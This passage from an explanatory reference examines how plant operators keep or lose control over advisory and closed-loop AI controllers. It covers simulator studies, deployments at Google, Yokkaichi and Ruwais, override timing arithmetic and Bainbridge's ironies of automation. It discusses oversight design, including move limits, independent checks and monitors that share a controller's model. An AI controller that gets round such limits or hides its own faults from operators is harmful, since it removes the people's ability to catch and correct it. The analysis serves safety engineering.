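The diagram recommended ranges, so a second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), chose an exact figure. For the pressure fault, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program suggested 5.6. If the second program's figure fell outside the range, the participant saw the range instead.

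This is a sensible safeguard, but it also shows how advice can hide options. The participant saw only one number, although the diagram gave a range of acceptable values. The AI also listed only the necessary actions, so its instructions were shorter than the normal procedures, which take the reader through troubleshooting, action and monitoring.

The table gives average times for the 21 people in each group whose performance Mietkiewicz and colleagues analysed. Reaction time is how long a participant took to switch the relevant control from automatic to manual, and response time is how long they took to make the main correction. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

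| Fault | Reaction time without AI | With AI | p | Response time without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The AI group reacted much faster to the two simpler faults. Some of this gain probably came from earlier information rather than better decisions, since the suggestion box could identify a fault before the alarm sounded.

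*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, treats the response time for the cooling fault as a survival time, meaning how long the participant kept the temperature under control. If the 2024 figure measures the same thing, a lower number is worse, and the AI group did slightly worse, though the difference may be due to chance.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also graded overall performance. The AI group did better on the pressure fault, somewhat better on the nitrogen fault (p = 0.05) and no better in the alarm flood. The grades add little information beyond the times, because they depended mainly on how quickly people recovered from the low-pressure alarm.

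During each run, the experimenters asked participants three questions about the current state of the plant and what would happen next. The AI group scored significantly lower overall, but the groups did not differ significantly when participants rated their own awareness afterwards. People with the AI may therefore have understood less without noticing, which would weaken the claim that operators can judge the advice they get. The two methods don't measure exactly the same thing, so the results only suggest this.

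Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the AI. The shortened instructions could be part of the reason, because anyone who followed them skipped the troubleshooting that would have taught them what was wrong. Within the AI group, however, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions tended to score higher on awareness. Perhaps attentive people both followed the advice and understood the plant.

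The 2024 paper also claims that the AI reduced workload, but the evidence for this is weaker. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. Only frustration was clearly lower with the AI, and the difference in heart rate was borderline.

The experiment leaves two of the four premises largely untested. Abbas and colleagues treat the learning program's figures as ideal for this simulated plant, so participants had little wrong advice to catch, and the results do not measure how much of it they would have caught. Participants also had no production target to meet and no manager to face if they refused the advice.

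Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that operators should use the system's advice when they don't have time to follow the normal procedures, and otherwise work through the procedures. This is reasonable in general, but it doesn't fit well with the results from the alarm flood, where people were under the most pressure and the advice made little measurable difference. The researchers also propose a "What If" display, which seems more promising. It would show the likely results of following a recommendation and let operators compare alternatives.

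### Later analyses and newer studies

The comparison of people with and without AI was part of a larger experiment with 92 participants in four groups. Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 of the participants. The first group had an unsorted alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI as well.

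Adding the AI again led to faster recovery and fewer alarms on the two simpler faults. On the nitrogen fault, it also led to more accurate settings and safer outcomes. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The proportion of people who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly in any of the three cases.

Sorting the alarms by priority, by contrast, did reduce the error rate in the alarm flood (p = 0.034). Amazu and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, and a few would probably come out significant by chance, so this is weak evidence. Still, a plant manager whose operators struggle with alarm floods might want to prioritize the alarms before buying an AI system.

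In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) studied 41 participants and found smaller pupils in the AI group (p = 0.003), which they interpret as a lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. A lower mental load may be a benefit, but it could also mean that people were thinking less about the plant.

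All these papers draw on the same experiment, so they refine its results without replicating them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes the formaldehyde experiment in a review that informs its recommendations on how to study people who use an algorithm repeatedly. Long-term use is an important gap in the experiment, because participants trained for one hour and handled the faults in the next. A real operator might see good advice every day for six months and stop checking it, or see three bad recommendations in a week and ignore the system from then on.

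With language models, operators can also ask questions. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a conversational assistant for the people who staff the control room of a particle physics experiment at CERN around the clock. The assistant would guide them through a diagnosis step by step. They could trace its advice back to the underlying documents, which would help them judge the advice if they had time to open the documents. The planned evaluation covers trust and perceived workload as well as accuracy and speed.

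### Advice that people ignore or refuse

The formaldehyde experiment also produced plenty of evidence that people don't simply obey the AI. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants with the AI preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they were running out of time. Several didn't notice its suggestions at first, and others followed them but skipped crucial steps.

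Some participants tried to follow the AI and the procedures together but found the overlap confusing. When the two seemed to conflict, they stopped following the AI. In hindsight this was often unjustified, since the AI's advice was good, but it was not irrational for people who had known the system for an hour and could not tell which source was right.

The volunteers didn't always obey people either. During the alarm flood, the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them did so exclusively because the other alarms kept distracting them. They would probably have been distracted in the same way if an AI had given the instruction.

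Abbas and colleagues compare two individuals in the AI group. One relied on the on-screen procedures and took longer to recover, with more alarms and worse consequences. The other followed the AI, including its exact figures, and recovered faster, but rated the AI as an additional load. Two people are very weak evidence, but they illustrate that refusing good advice can lead to a worse outcome and that using it takes effort.

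Over-reliance and rejection can therefore occur in the same room, with the same software, and average results do not show this. For the pressure fault, reaction times varied much more among people with the AI (a standard deviation of 131 seconds) than among those without it (46 seconds), as one would expect if some acted on the first suggestion and others missed it. At a plant, rejection can go as far as leaving a tool unused, as happened at a Dutch pharmaceutical site.

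### The alarm assistant at Port Arthur

Some refineries already use advisory AI. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), an article from the supplier Honeywell, describes the company's Experion Operations Assistant, which summarizes what is happening for operators and guides their responses. Ford reports that the assistant predicted potential alarm incidents up to ten minutes in advance at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery.

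With ten minutes' warning, the operator of the illustrative reactor might learn that the temperature was heading for 90 °C while it was still at 83 °C, and have time to check the stirrer before adjusting the feed. This kind of advice directly improves one of the four conditions, the time the operator has to think.

The figure comes from a company with a product to sell, and "up to" gives the best case. Ford doesn't report the average warning time, how many warnings were false, how many alarms came without warning, or what operators did in response. Some of this is hard to measure once the assistant is in use. If an operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, the action may have prevented the alarm, or there may never have been a problem. Engineers could test the predictions by running the assistant for a few months without showing them to anyone, then comparing them with the alarms that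 occurred.

Ford acknowledges that another alert may only add clutter, and that a recommendation can be technically correct but wrong for the actual conditions. The article presents advisory use as a trial in which operators see whether the recommendations are sound before the company lets AI act by itself. It therefore matters what an operator's acceptance of a recommendation shows about its quality.

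### What a 95% acceptance rate hides

Suppose the AI on the reactor makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The operator refuses 10 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Operator accepts | Operator refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

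Of the system's 1,000 recommendations, 95% are right, and the operator accepts 95%. The operator stops only 10 of the 50 wrong recommendations, so 40 wrong changes reach the process. A manager who saw only the two percentages could easily miss this and conclude that the operator's judgement is excellent. The acceptance rate would also be 95% if the operator had refused all 50 wrong recommendations and no others, or had refused 50 right ones and stopped no errors.

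The operator did better than chance, catching ten errors when fifty random refusals would have caught two or three on average. But four out of five refusals were mistaken. If all mistakes were equally harmful, the plant would do better without the check, with 50 mistakes instead of 80. The check is worth having only if a wrong change does more than four times as much harm as a missed improvement. On a reactor it probably does, since a missed improvement means slightly less product, while a wrong increase could lead to a shutdown or worse.

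A safety analyst could also wrongly apply the usual one-in-ten failure rate for alarm responses to operators checking advice. The analyst would then predict that 5 of the 50 errors get through, when 40 actually do.

The operator clearly decided the 50 refusals, including the 40 bad ones. In the 40 wrong acceptances, the AI in practice made the decision, unless the operator would have made the same mistake unaided. The log records a human action because the operator entered the setpoint, but the operator was mostly carrying out the AI's recommendation.

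The 910 cases in which the operator accepted a correct recommendation are the hardest to classify, because the log looks the same whether the operator reached the answer independently or simply clicked. The low catch rate suggests that operators gave many of these recommendations little scrutiny, although wrong recommendations might also be unusually hard to spot. In Rammert's terms (as applied by this reference), all 1,000 cases are shared actions, because even a refusal is a response to something the AI proposed. The operator's share probably ranged from almost nothing to large.

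The table also omits problems on which the AI made no recommendation, so it can't show the kind of automation bias in which operators miss a problem because the system missed it.

A plant could learn more in a training simulator, where operators would write down their own feed rate before seeing the AI's, and engineers would deliberately make some of the AI's figures wrong. If operators usually switched to the AI's figure even when it was wrong, the AI would be making the choice in advisory mode too.

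## When the system acts and the operator supervises

In closed-loop mode, instead of judging proposals, the operator has to notice changes the AI has already made and decide whether to leave them alone. The operator still has real control, but only if they notice a change soon enough to affect the outcome. That depends partly on the controller's design and partly on how fast the process moves.

### From measurement to move

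A closed-loop AI controller repeats a short cycle. It reads the sensors, calculates a move, checks the move against its limits, sends it to the process and waits for new measurements. On the reactor, the readings would include the temperature, the feed rate and how far the cooling valve is open.

Some controllers search for each move as model predictive control does, but with a model learned from data. If that model is wrong, a move that satisfies every limit in the calculation can still violate one in the plant.

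Reinforcement learning does most of the searching beforehand. During training, usually on a simulator, the program tries moves and receives a numerical reward for each result. It gradually arrives at a policy, a rule that turns readings directly into moves. Engineers write the reward, which for a process that uses steam to hold a liquid level might be

r = −(steam used) − w × (deviation from the target level)

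In an invented example, a policy's score is −(steam used + w × percentage drift in level), and training favours the higher score. One policy uses 60 units of steam and lets the level drift by 4%, while another uses 80 units and lets it drift by 1%. If w is 5, they score −80 and −85, so training favours the policy that uses less steam. If w is 10, they score −100 and −90, so training favours the one that keeps the level steadier. The value of w, which nobody on shift sees, sets a trade-off between steam and drift that operators used to judge by feel.

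When the AI acts under an operator's supervision, engineers restrict the range of its moves and often the size of each step. A separate program should check every move before it reaches the process, because the AI's own check relies on the same model that produced the move. Ordinary control takes over if a check fails, the connection drops, or the operator switches the AI off.

Switching the AI off doesn't necessarily undo its last change. If the reactor's feed controller keeps the last setpoint, the extra 5% continues to flow until somebody lowers the setpoint. Engineers can prevent this by specifying a safe feed rate for the controller to return to when the AI is switched off.

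The safety instrumented system is outside this cycle and works the same way whatever moves the AI makes. But the AI can affect how often the safety system has to act. If the AI runs the reactor closer to the limit and the temperature reaches 95 °C twice as often, accidents will be twice as frequent, even though the shutdown equipment is as reliable as before.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

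An early and well-described case of AI moving from giving advice to taking action occurred outside the process industries, in the cooling systems of Google's data centres. Their pumps, chillers and cooling towers are familiar to chemical engineers, but overheated servers are much less dangerous than a runaway reaction.

The 2016 system only made recommendations. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. In tests on a live data centre, cooling energy use fell by 40%, and the overhead part of PUE fell by 15%.

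The choice of objective can determine a lot without anyone noticing, as PUE illustrates. If the rooms get warmer and the fans inside the servers speed up, the extra electricity counts as computing energy, so PUE can improve while total consumption rises. A temperature limit prevents this only if whoever set it took the fans into account.

By August 2018, the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system sends a snapshot of sensor readings every five minutes to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. Out of billions of possible actions, the AI discards those in which it has low confidence and selects the ones that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. The local control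 system checks the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

The data-centre operators defined the safety constraints that the AI applies in the cloud. They can end AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then take over gradually. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

The human step was removed because carrying out the recommendations took operators too much effort and supervision. They had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines rather than fewer, but they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Their request doesn't show that human approval was useless. Before removing it, one would want to know how many recommendations the operators had refused and how many of those refusals were right, and Gamble and Gao report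 neither figure.

Under direct control, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, so a changing mix of seasons might explain part of the improvement. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 40% figure from 2016, because the two use different measures.

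Gamble and Gao say that they deliberately gave the AI a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. This was sensible, because when nobody vets individual moves, the limits have to stop the bad ones a person might have refused. It also made the operators' role in writing the constraints more important. In Rammert's terms, as this reference applies them, these operators helped set the frame, which the operators of the illustrative reactor may never have done.

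### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, has run under a learning controller for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, and rain or snow could suddenly upset the balance. The plant had tried and failed to automate the job with its ordinary controllers and with model-based control.

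The control-system supplier Yokogawa began working on the problem in August 2020, using FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), the two companies first trained the program on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

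A six-month advisory stage followed, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. Operators reviewed the AI's valve settings and entered the ones they accepted. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

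The AI set the valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It had more direct access to the process than the AI on the illustrative reactor, which can only change the setpoint of a basic control loop. Rule-based limits restricted its moves. The existing alarms, the emergency shutdown and the interlocks (which block an operation unless certain conditions hold) stayed active, and operators could return to ordinary control. Sakura's principle was that the AI should never be the only safety barrier.

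The column ran for all 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% lower steam use and CO₂ emissions than under manual control, but this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption.

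Some of the gain may come from constant attention rather than better judgement. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the AI can operate both valves at the same time, which a person can't do. They add that it sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of, and that people can learn from watching it do so.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on how well the controller handled changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model could remain in use after modifications during the maintenance shutdown. According to the later interview article, a new, more stable version went into operation in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both accounts may be true if "the same model" includes a refined version of it, but then engineers share the credit for the stable year with the AI's robustness.

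No operator took over manually during the 35 days, but that partly reflects how free operators felt to do so in a subsidised, closely watched trial that everyone wanted to succeed. A member of the production team recalled that several operators phoned to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. They may have been right to leave it running, since the product stayed good, and they have since become comfortable with it.

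The evidence is strong for this one column and these two valves. ENEOS Materials chose them because conventional control had failed there, and Sakura advises against replacing ordinary controllers that work well. The model works within 5% of the target level, and the staff would like to narrow this margin to about 2%. They also hope to use the AI in the polymerisation plant downstream, where they expect a harder problem. Yokogawa began selling the technology in February 2023 as a service for edge controllers, industrial computers installed close to the equipment.

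### Honeywell's pilot at Ruwais

While the AI at Yokkaichi handles a difficult but routine adjustment, Honeywell's pilot with the petrochemical company Borouge used an AI agent for abnormal situations, in which plants have traditionally relied on the operator to step in. At Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, the agent detected and corrected these situations "with minimal operator oversight", as Ford puts it.

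The companies announced their partnership in June 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais*, and ran trials in live production that year. The results, which Borouge announced on 7 January 2026, indicated the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). These figures are estimates of what the technology could achieve, not savings that Borouge had recorded, although Energy Connects omits the word "potential", which makes them sound more like measurements.

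In June 2026, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a product based on this work, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Honeywell (2026) says the product makes recommendations and automated decisions, and acts on the operator's behalf to help resolve anomalies. In several pilots, it predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance. Borouge still planned to demonstrate the technology further and assess where it could be scaled up.

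Readers can't tell from the word "autonomous" in these announcements which mode the system runs in. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot* (2026) describes a system that recommends corrective actions and executes them in some cases. One would need a list of those cases to know when the system decides and when the operator does. Ford wants companies to spell out which actions an AI can only suggest, which it can carry out itself, and when it has to give way to operators or to the plant's older automation. The announcements also don't report how many incidents the system handled or how often an operator had to intervene. Both figures would be better evidence of the agent's performance than an estimate of future efficiency.

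Honeywell expects the product to widen operators' responsibilities and to help less experienced people run plants. Both changes could make it harder for operators to override the product. An operator who supervises two units instead of one has less time for each. And if the AI handles the ordinary upsets, the operator takes over mainly when its correction has failed, by which time the process has moved further from normal. Bainbridge (1983) similarly argued that when someone has to take over by hand from any automated system, something is probably already wrong and the remedy is likely to be unusual.

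### How people choose between automatic and manual control

An override is useful only if people use it at the right moments. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied when people take over from automation, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave three controllers on automatic or run them manually, and the experimenters introduced faults.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments in which participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. The ratings in the first experiment showed that a fault affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which it happened. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the form of the model as

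Trust(t) = φ₁ · Trust(t − 1) + A₁ · Performance(t)

The number φ₁ measures how much trust carries over from one trial to the next, and A₁ measures how strongly the latest performance affects it. If φ₁ were 0.7, for example, and a fault lowered trust by 10 points, trust would still be 7 points lower one trial later and 3.4 points lower after three. An operator may therefore keep distrusting a controller after engineers have repaired it, or keep trusting one that has just begun to fail.

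Trust alone didn't predict what people did. In the second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. As Lee and See summarise in *Trust in automation*, people with high self-confidence and low trust tend towards manual control, while people with low self-confidence and high trust tend towards automatic control. The third experiment confirmed the model with different faults. Some of the model's close fit comes from the term for individual bias, which describes each participant's habits without explaining them.

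In the fourth experiment, participants monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This suggests that operators may be paying little attention when a controller with a long record of good performance makes a mistake.

In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that people took over from the automation when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when a disturbance made manual control difficult. The rest continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Effort can't explain the difference, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command.

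However, *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, reviews the pasteurisation research and reports that participants turned to the automation when they could no longer manage manually, even though it was unreliable. The bias towards manual control may therefore depend on the fault or on how the experimenters set up the task. Lee and See also note that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but not have time to engage it.

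People may also delegate differently to a machine than to a colleague. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust influenced the decision more when participants knew they were delegating to a machine. They may have felt that they kept final responsibility when delegating to a machine but shared it when delegating to a person.

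Lee and Moray's results are somewhat reassuring about override in the reactor, since people did abandon automation that had plainly failed. A feed rate that is 5% too high for the current state of the stirrer is much less obvious, because the AI still appears to be working normally. The results also suggest that an operator who has taken the feed away from the AI might persist with manual control when ordinary automatic control would do better. A good fallback should therefore make it as easy to return to a simple controller as to take over by hand.

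### Whether there is time to override

An override can change the outcome only if the operator has enough time for everything that has to happen. For a rising temperature, the condition is

(T_shutdown − T_alarm) / rate > t_diagnose + t_act + t_respond

The left side is the time between the alarm and the shutdown. The right side is the time the operator needs to find the cause and make a correction, plus the time the process needs to respond.

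Suppose the AI has raised the feed, the cooling can't keep up, and the reactor's temperature is climbing by 0.5 °C a minute. The operator has 10 minutes between the alarm at 90 °C and the shutdown at 95 °C, but stopping the rise takes 12 minutes: 6 to diagnose the problem, 2 to act, and another 4 for the temperature to stop climbing.

In this example, the operator does everything correctly and cuts the feed after 8 minutes, when the reactor is at 94 °C. The safety instrumented system still shuts the reactor down two minutes later. Its shutdown rule determines the outcome, even though the event log would record a human override.

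Moving the alarm to 88 °C leaves 14 minutes. The operator cuts the feed at 92 °C, and the temperature stops rising at 94 °C, one degree below the shutdown. The table also shows what happens if the temperature climbs twice as fast. (All figures are invented.)

| Alarm | Rise per minute | Time before shutdown | Time needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 0.5 °C | 10 min | 12 min | −2 min |
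| 88 °C | 0.5 °C | 14 min | 12 min | +2 min |
| 88 °C | 1 °C | 7 min | 12 min | −5 min |
| 83 °C | 1 °C | 12 min | 12 min | 0 |

An alarm at 88 °C leaves little margin. A rise of just under 0.6 °C a minute would use it up in those 14 minutes, and the rate may well increase during that time because a hotter mixture usually reacts faster. An alarm at 83 °C would give more time, but it would be so close to the normal 80 °C that harmless fluctuations might set it off every shift, and operators would learn to ignore it.

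The 6 minutes for diagnosis could also be optimistic. In the formaldehyde experiment, volunteers without AI advice took about 6 minutes on average to make the main correction when the nitrogen supply failed. An average is the wrong figure to use here because diagnosis will often take longer, and the override needs to work in those cases too.

A prediction 5 minutes before the 90 °C alarm would turn the 2-minute shortfall into a 3-minute margin. Early warning of the kind Honeywell reports would be useful here, but it helps least when the AI itself has caused the rise. A controller that raised the feed because its model overestimated the cooling would probably also predict a safe temperature, so the warning has to come from a system that doesn't share the controller's sensors and model.

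Another remedy is for the operator to act before diagnosing. If the procedure is to switch off the AI and return the feed to its earlier value at once, this takes 2 minutes, the process responds in 4, and the 90 °C alarm leaves enough time. The plant loses some production whenever the alarm turns out to be harmless. The operator must stop the AI rather than just cancel its last move, because a controller on a five-minute cycle like Google's could make another move before the operator has finished diagnosing the previous one.

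Engineers can also automate this precaution with a program that cuts the feed at 88 °C. Lee and See mention a proposal to give automation final authority over time-critical decisions, because people may not have time to engage the automation themselves. The shutdown system already has that authority at 95 °C. An automatic feed cut would extend it to a milder, more easily reversed action and leave the operator free to find the cause. Engineers would also be using a rule to make a decision that the plant's procedures may still describe as the operator's.

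### Where the decision lies

In closed-loop mode, the AI decides each individual move. The AI, rather than a person, chooses each valve opening at Yokkaichi and chose each combination of pumps and chillers at Google. It would be misleading to say that the operator decided on the 5% increase by leaving the AI switched on.

But the limits can determine even a single move. Suppose the AI raises the feed by 10%, the most its range allows. To find out whether the limit mattered, engineers can replay the recorded measurements on a copy of the AI with a wider range. If the copy chooses 14%, the limit determined the 10% figure, and whoever set the limit made the decision that mattered. If the copy still chooses 10%, the limit made no difference. An AI that spends most of its time at the edge of its range decides very little, however sophisticated its calculations are.

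Replaying a move with a different objective is less informative, because a large enough change to the objective will alter almost any move. The objective's influence is visible across many moves. If the feed stays near the cooling limit all month, engineers should look at how the reward weighs product against the margin below that limit. One strange increase in an otherwise cautious month suggests a bad sensor reading or a gap in what the AI has learned. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning, and says that building knowledge of process control into it makes a controller reliable. If so, engineers now make many of the decisions an experienced operator once made at the valves, and they make them when they write the reward function, before the AI starts work.

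An operator can decide by overriding the system's move or by letting it stand. Letting it stand counts as a decision only if the operator knew about the move and could still have changed the result. If the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute and the operator waits for the alarm, then takes 6 minutes to diagnose the problem, an alarm at 90 °C comes too late for them to change the result, while one at 88 °C leaves barely enough time.

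Having time to intervene is not enough if operators aren't sure that the decision is theirs. The operators at Yokkaichi were able to stop the AI, and they usually seem to have had time to do so, since they had been adjusting the valves only about every 15 minutes. But those who phoned to ask permission left the decision to whoever answered.

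## How operators lose control, and what preserves it

The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned for permission had everything they needed to act except certainty that the decision was theirs. Operators can also lose control without any change to anyone's permissions.

Operators have control when they can actually see what is happening, understand it and change it in time, and have the authority to do so. Each of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. If a reactor's stirrer loses its blades but the sensor on its shaft still shows a normal speed, the operator can't see the problem. An operator who sees the temperature rising may wrongly blame the thermometer. Another may understand the problem but have too little time for an override, or may need a manager's consent to cut production.

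Formal authority satisfies only the last condition. A company can give operators the final say in writing but leave them with screens that don't show what they need to know. An operator can also sit in the control room for a whole shift without meeting any of the four conditions. Control varies by task too, so an operator may have firm control of the feed but almost no control of the cooling.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more general definition of control, meant to apply to a person, a company or all of humanity. Under this definition, being in control means choosing goals that one could realistically reach but that wouldn't come about anyway, and then reaching them reliably. This requires the ability to set and reset goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also requires enough capacity to deal with disturbances,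 which the paper calls requisite variety, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

Their loop matches seeing, understanding and intervening fairly well. Goal-setting fits an operator less well, because someone else sets the production target. A company could also be in control of its reactor by this definition while nobody in the control room is, if the reactor reliably meets its targets and shuts down safely when it has to. Chin and colleagues would accept that, since they hold that one must always ask who is in control and at what level. The narrower definition is more useful for a control room, because somebody there may have to act within ten minutes. Their point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it still applies directly.

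### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of how this happens in process plants is older than most of the equipment in them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make problems with the human operator worse instead of removing them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate every task that they know how to automate.
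2. Operators keep the remaining tasks, mainly checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't.
3. Taking over demands more skill than normal running does.
4. People gain and keep that skill by running the plant, which the automation now does for them.

If all four are true, operators will be least prepared when the plant most needs them. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

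Automation erodes three things, one of which is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced operator makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may become inexperienced again, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections.

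Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and operators who learned it only in a classroom may never have had much of it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

The third loss can happen within a single day. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind its current state, what they expect it to do next and what they plan to do about it. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation lacks this picture and has to act on very little information.

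Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways a worse task for operators than taking over. Vigilance studies had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no sound basis for judging whether those decisions are right.

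A critic should question the fourth step of the argument, which assumes that the automated tasks taught operators what they need for the remaining ones. That is plausible for the butadiene column, where working the valves by hand must have taught people a lot about how the column responds. It is less obvious for a refinery unit that has run on PID loops for decades. Adding an AI there takes away practice in choosing setpoints, but operators had already lost the practice in moving valves. Operators also get plenty of experience if alarms go off all day, as Bainbridge noted, so the argument applies most strongly to a plant that seldom has problems.

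A 2012 review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. The review looked at case studies from three fields, which provide examples of the ironies but can't establish how common they are.

### A fouled cooling jacket

Even a highly skilled operator can lose control if the automation hides a fault. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. The illustrative reactor can show how this happens, using invented figures and a simplified cooling model.

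The jacket around the reactor is a heat exchanger, because heat passes through its wall into the cooling water. Suppose that deposits build up on the wall, which engineers call fouling, and that each week the wall loses 5% of its original ability to pass heat. The reaction gives off as much heat as before. To push the same heat through a dirtier wall, the water has to be colder, so the basic control loop opens the valve and sends more water through. Two equations have to balance:

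heat through the wall = U·A·(T_reactor − T_jacket)

heat carried away = F·c·(T_jacket − T_inlet)

U measures how easily heat crosses the wall, A is the wall's area, F is the water flow and c is the heat a unit amount of water absorbs per degree. Suppose the water enters at 20 °C, the flow is proportional to the valve opening, and the clean jacket is at 50 °C when the valve is 40% open. If u is the fraction of the original U that remains, the valve must be 40 / (2 − 1/u) per cent open to hold the reactor at 80 °C.

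| Week | Heat transfer left | Jacket water | Valve opening | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 °C | 40% | 80 °C |
| 2 | 90% | 47 °C | 45% | 80 °C |
| 4 | 80% | 43 °C | 53% | 80 °C |
| 6 | 70% | 37 °C | 70% | 80 °C |
| 7 | 65% | 34 °C | 87% | 80 °C |
| 7⅓ | 63% | 33 °C | 95% | 80 °C |

The reactor temperature, which the operator watches most closely, stays constant while the valve opens, slowly at first. Losing the first tenth of the wall's capacity opens the valve by only five points, but the last loss, from 65% to 63%, opens it by eight. An operator who projected the valve's trend forward from week 4 would expect far more time than there is. The valve is fully open about a day after the last row of the table.

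Now the AI raises the feed by 5%, and the reaction gives off 5% more heat. With a clean jacket, the cooling valve would have opened from 40% to 44%. But the valve is already at 95%, and the cooling can remove only about 1% more heat at 80 °C. The temperature rises until an alarm at 90 °C alerts the operator to a fault that began seven weeks earlier.

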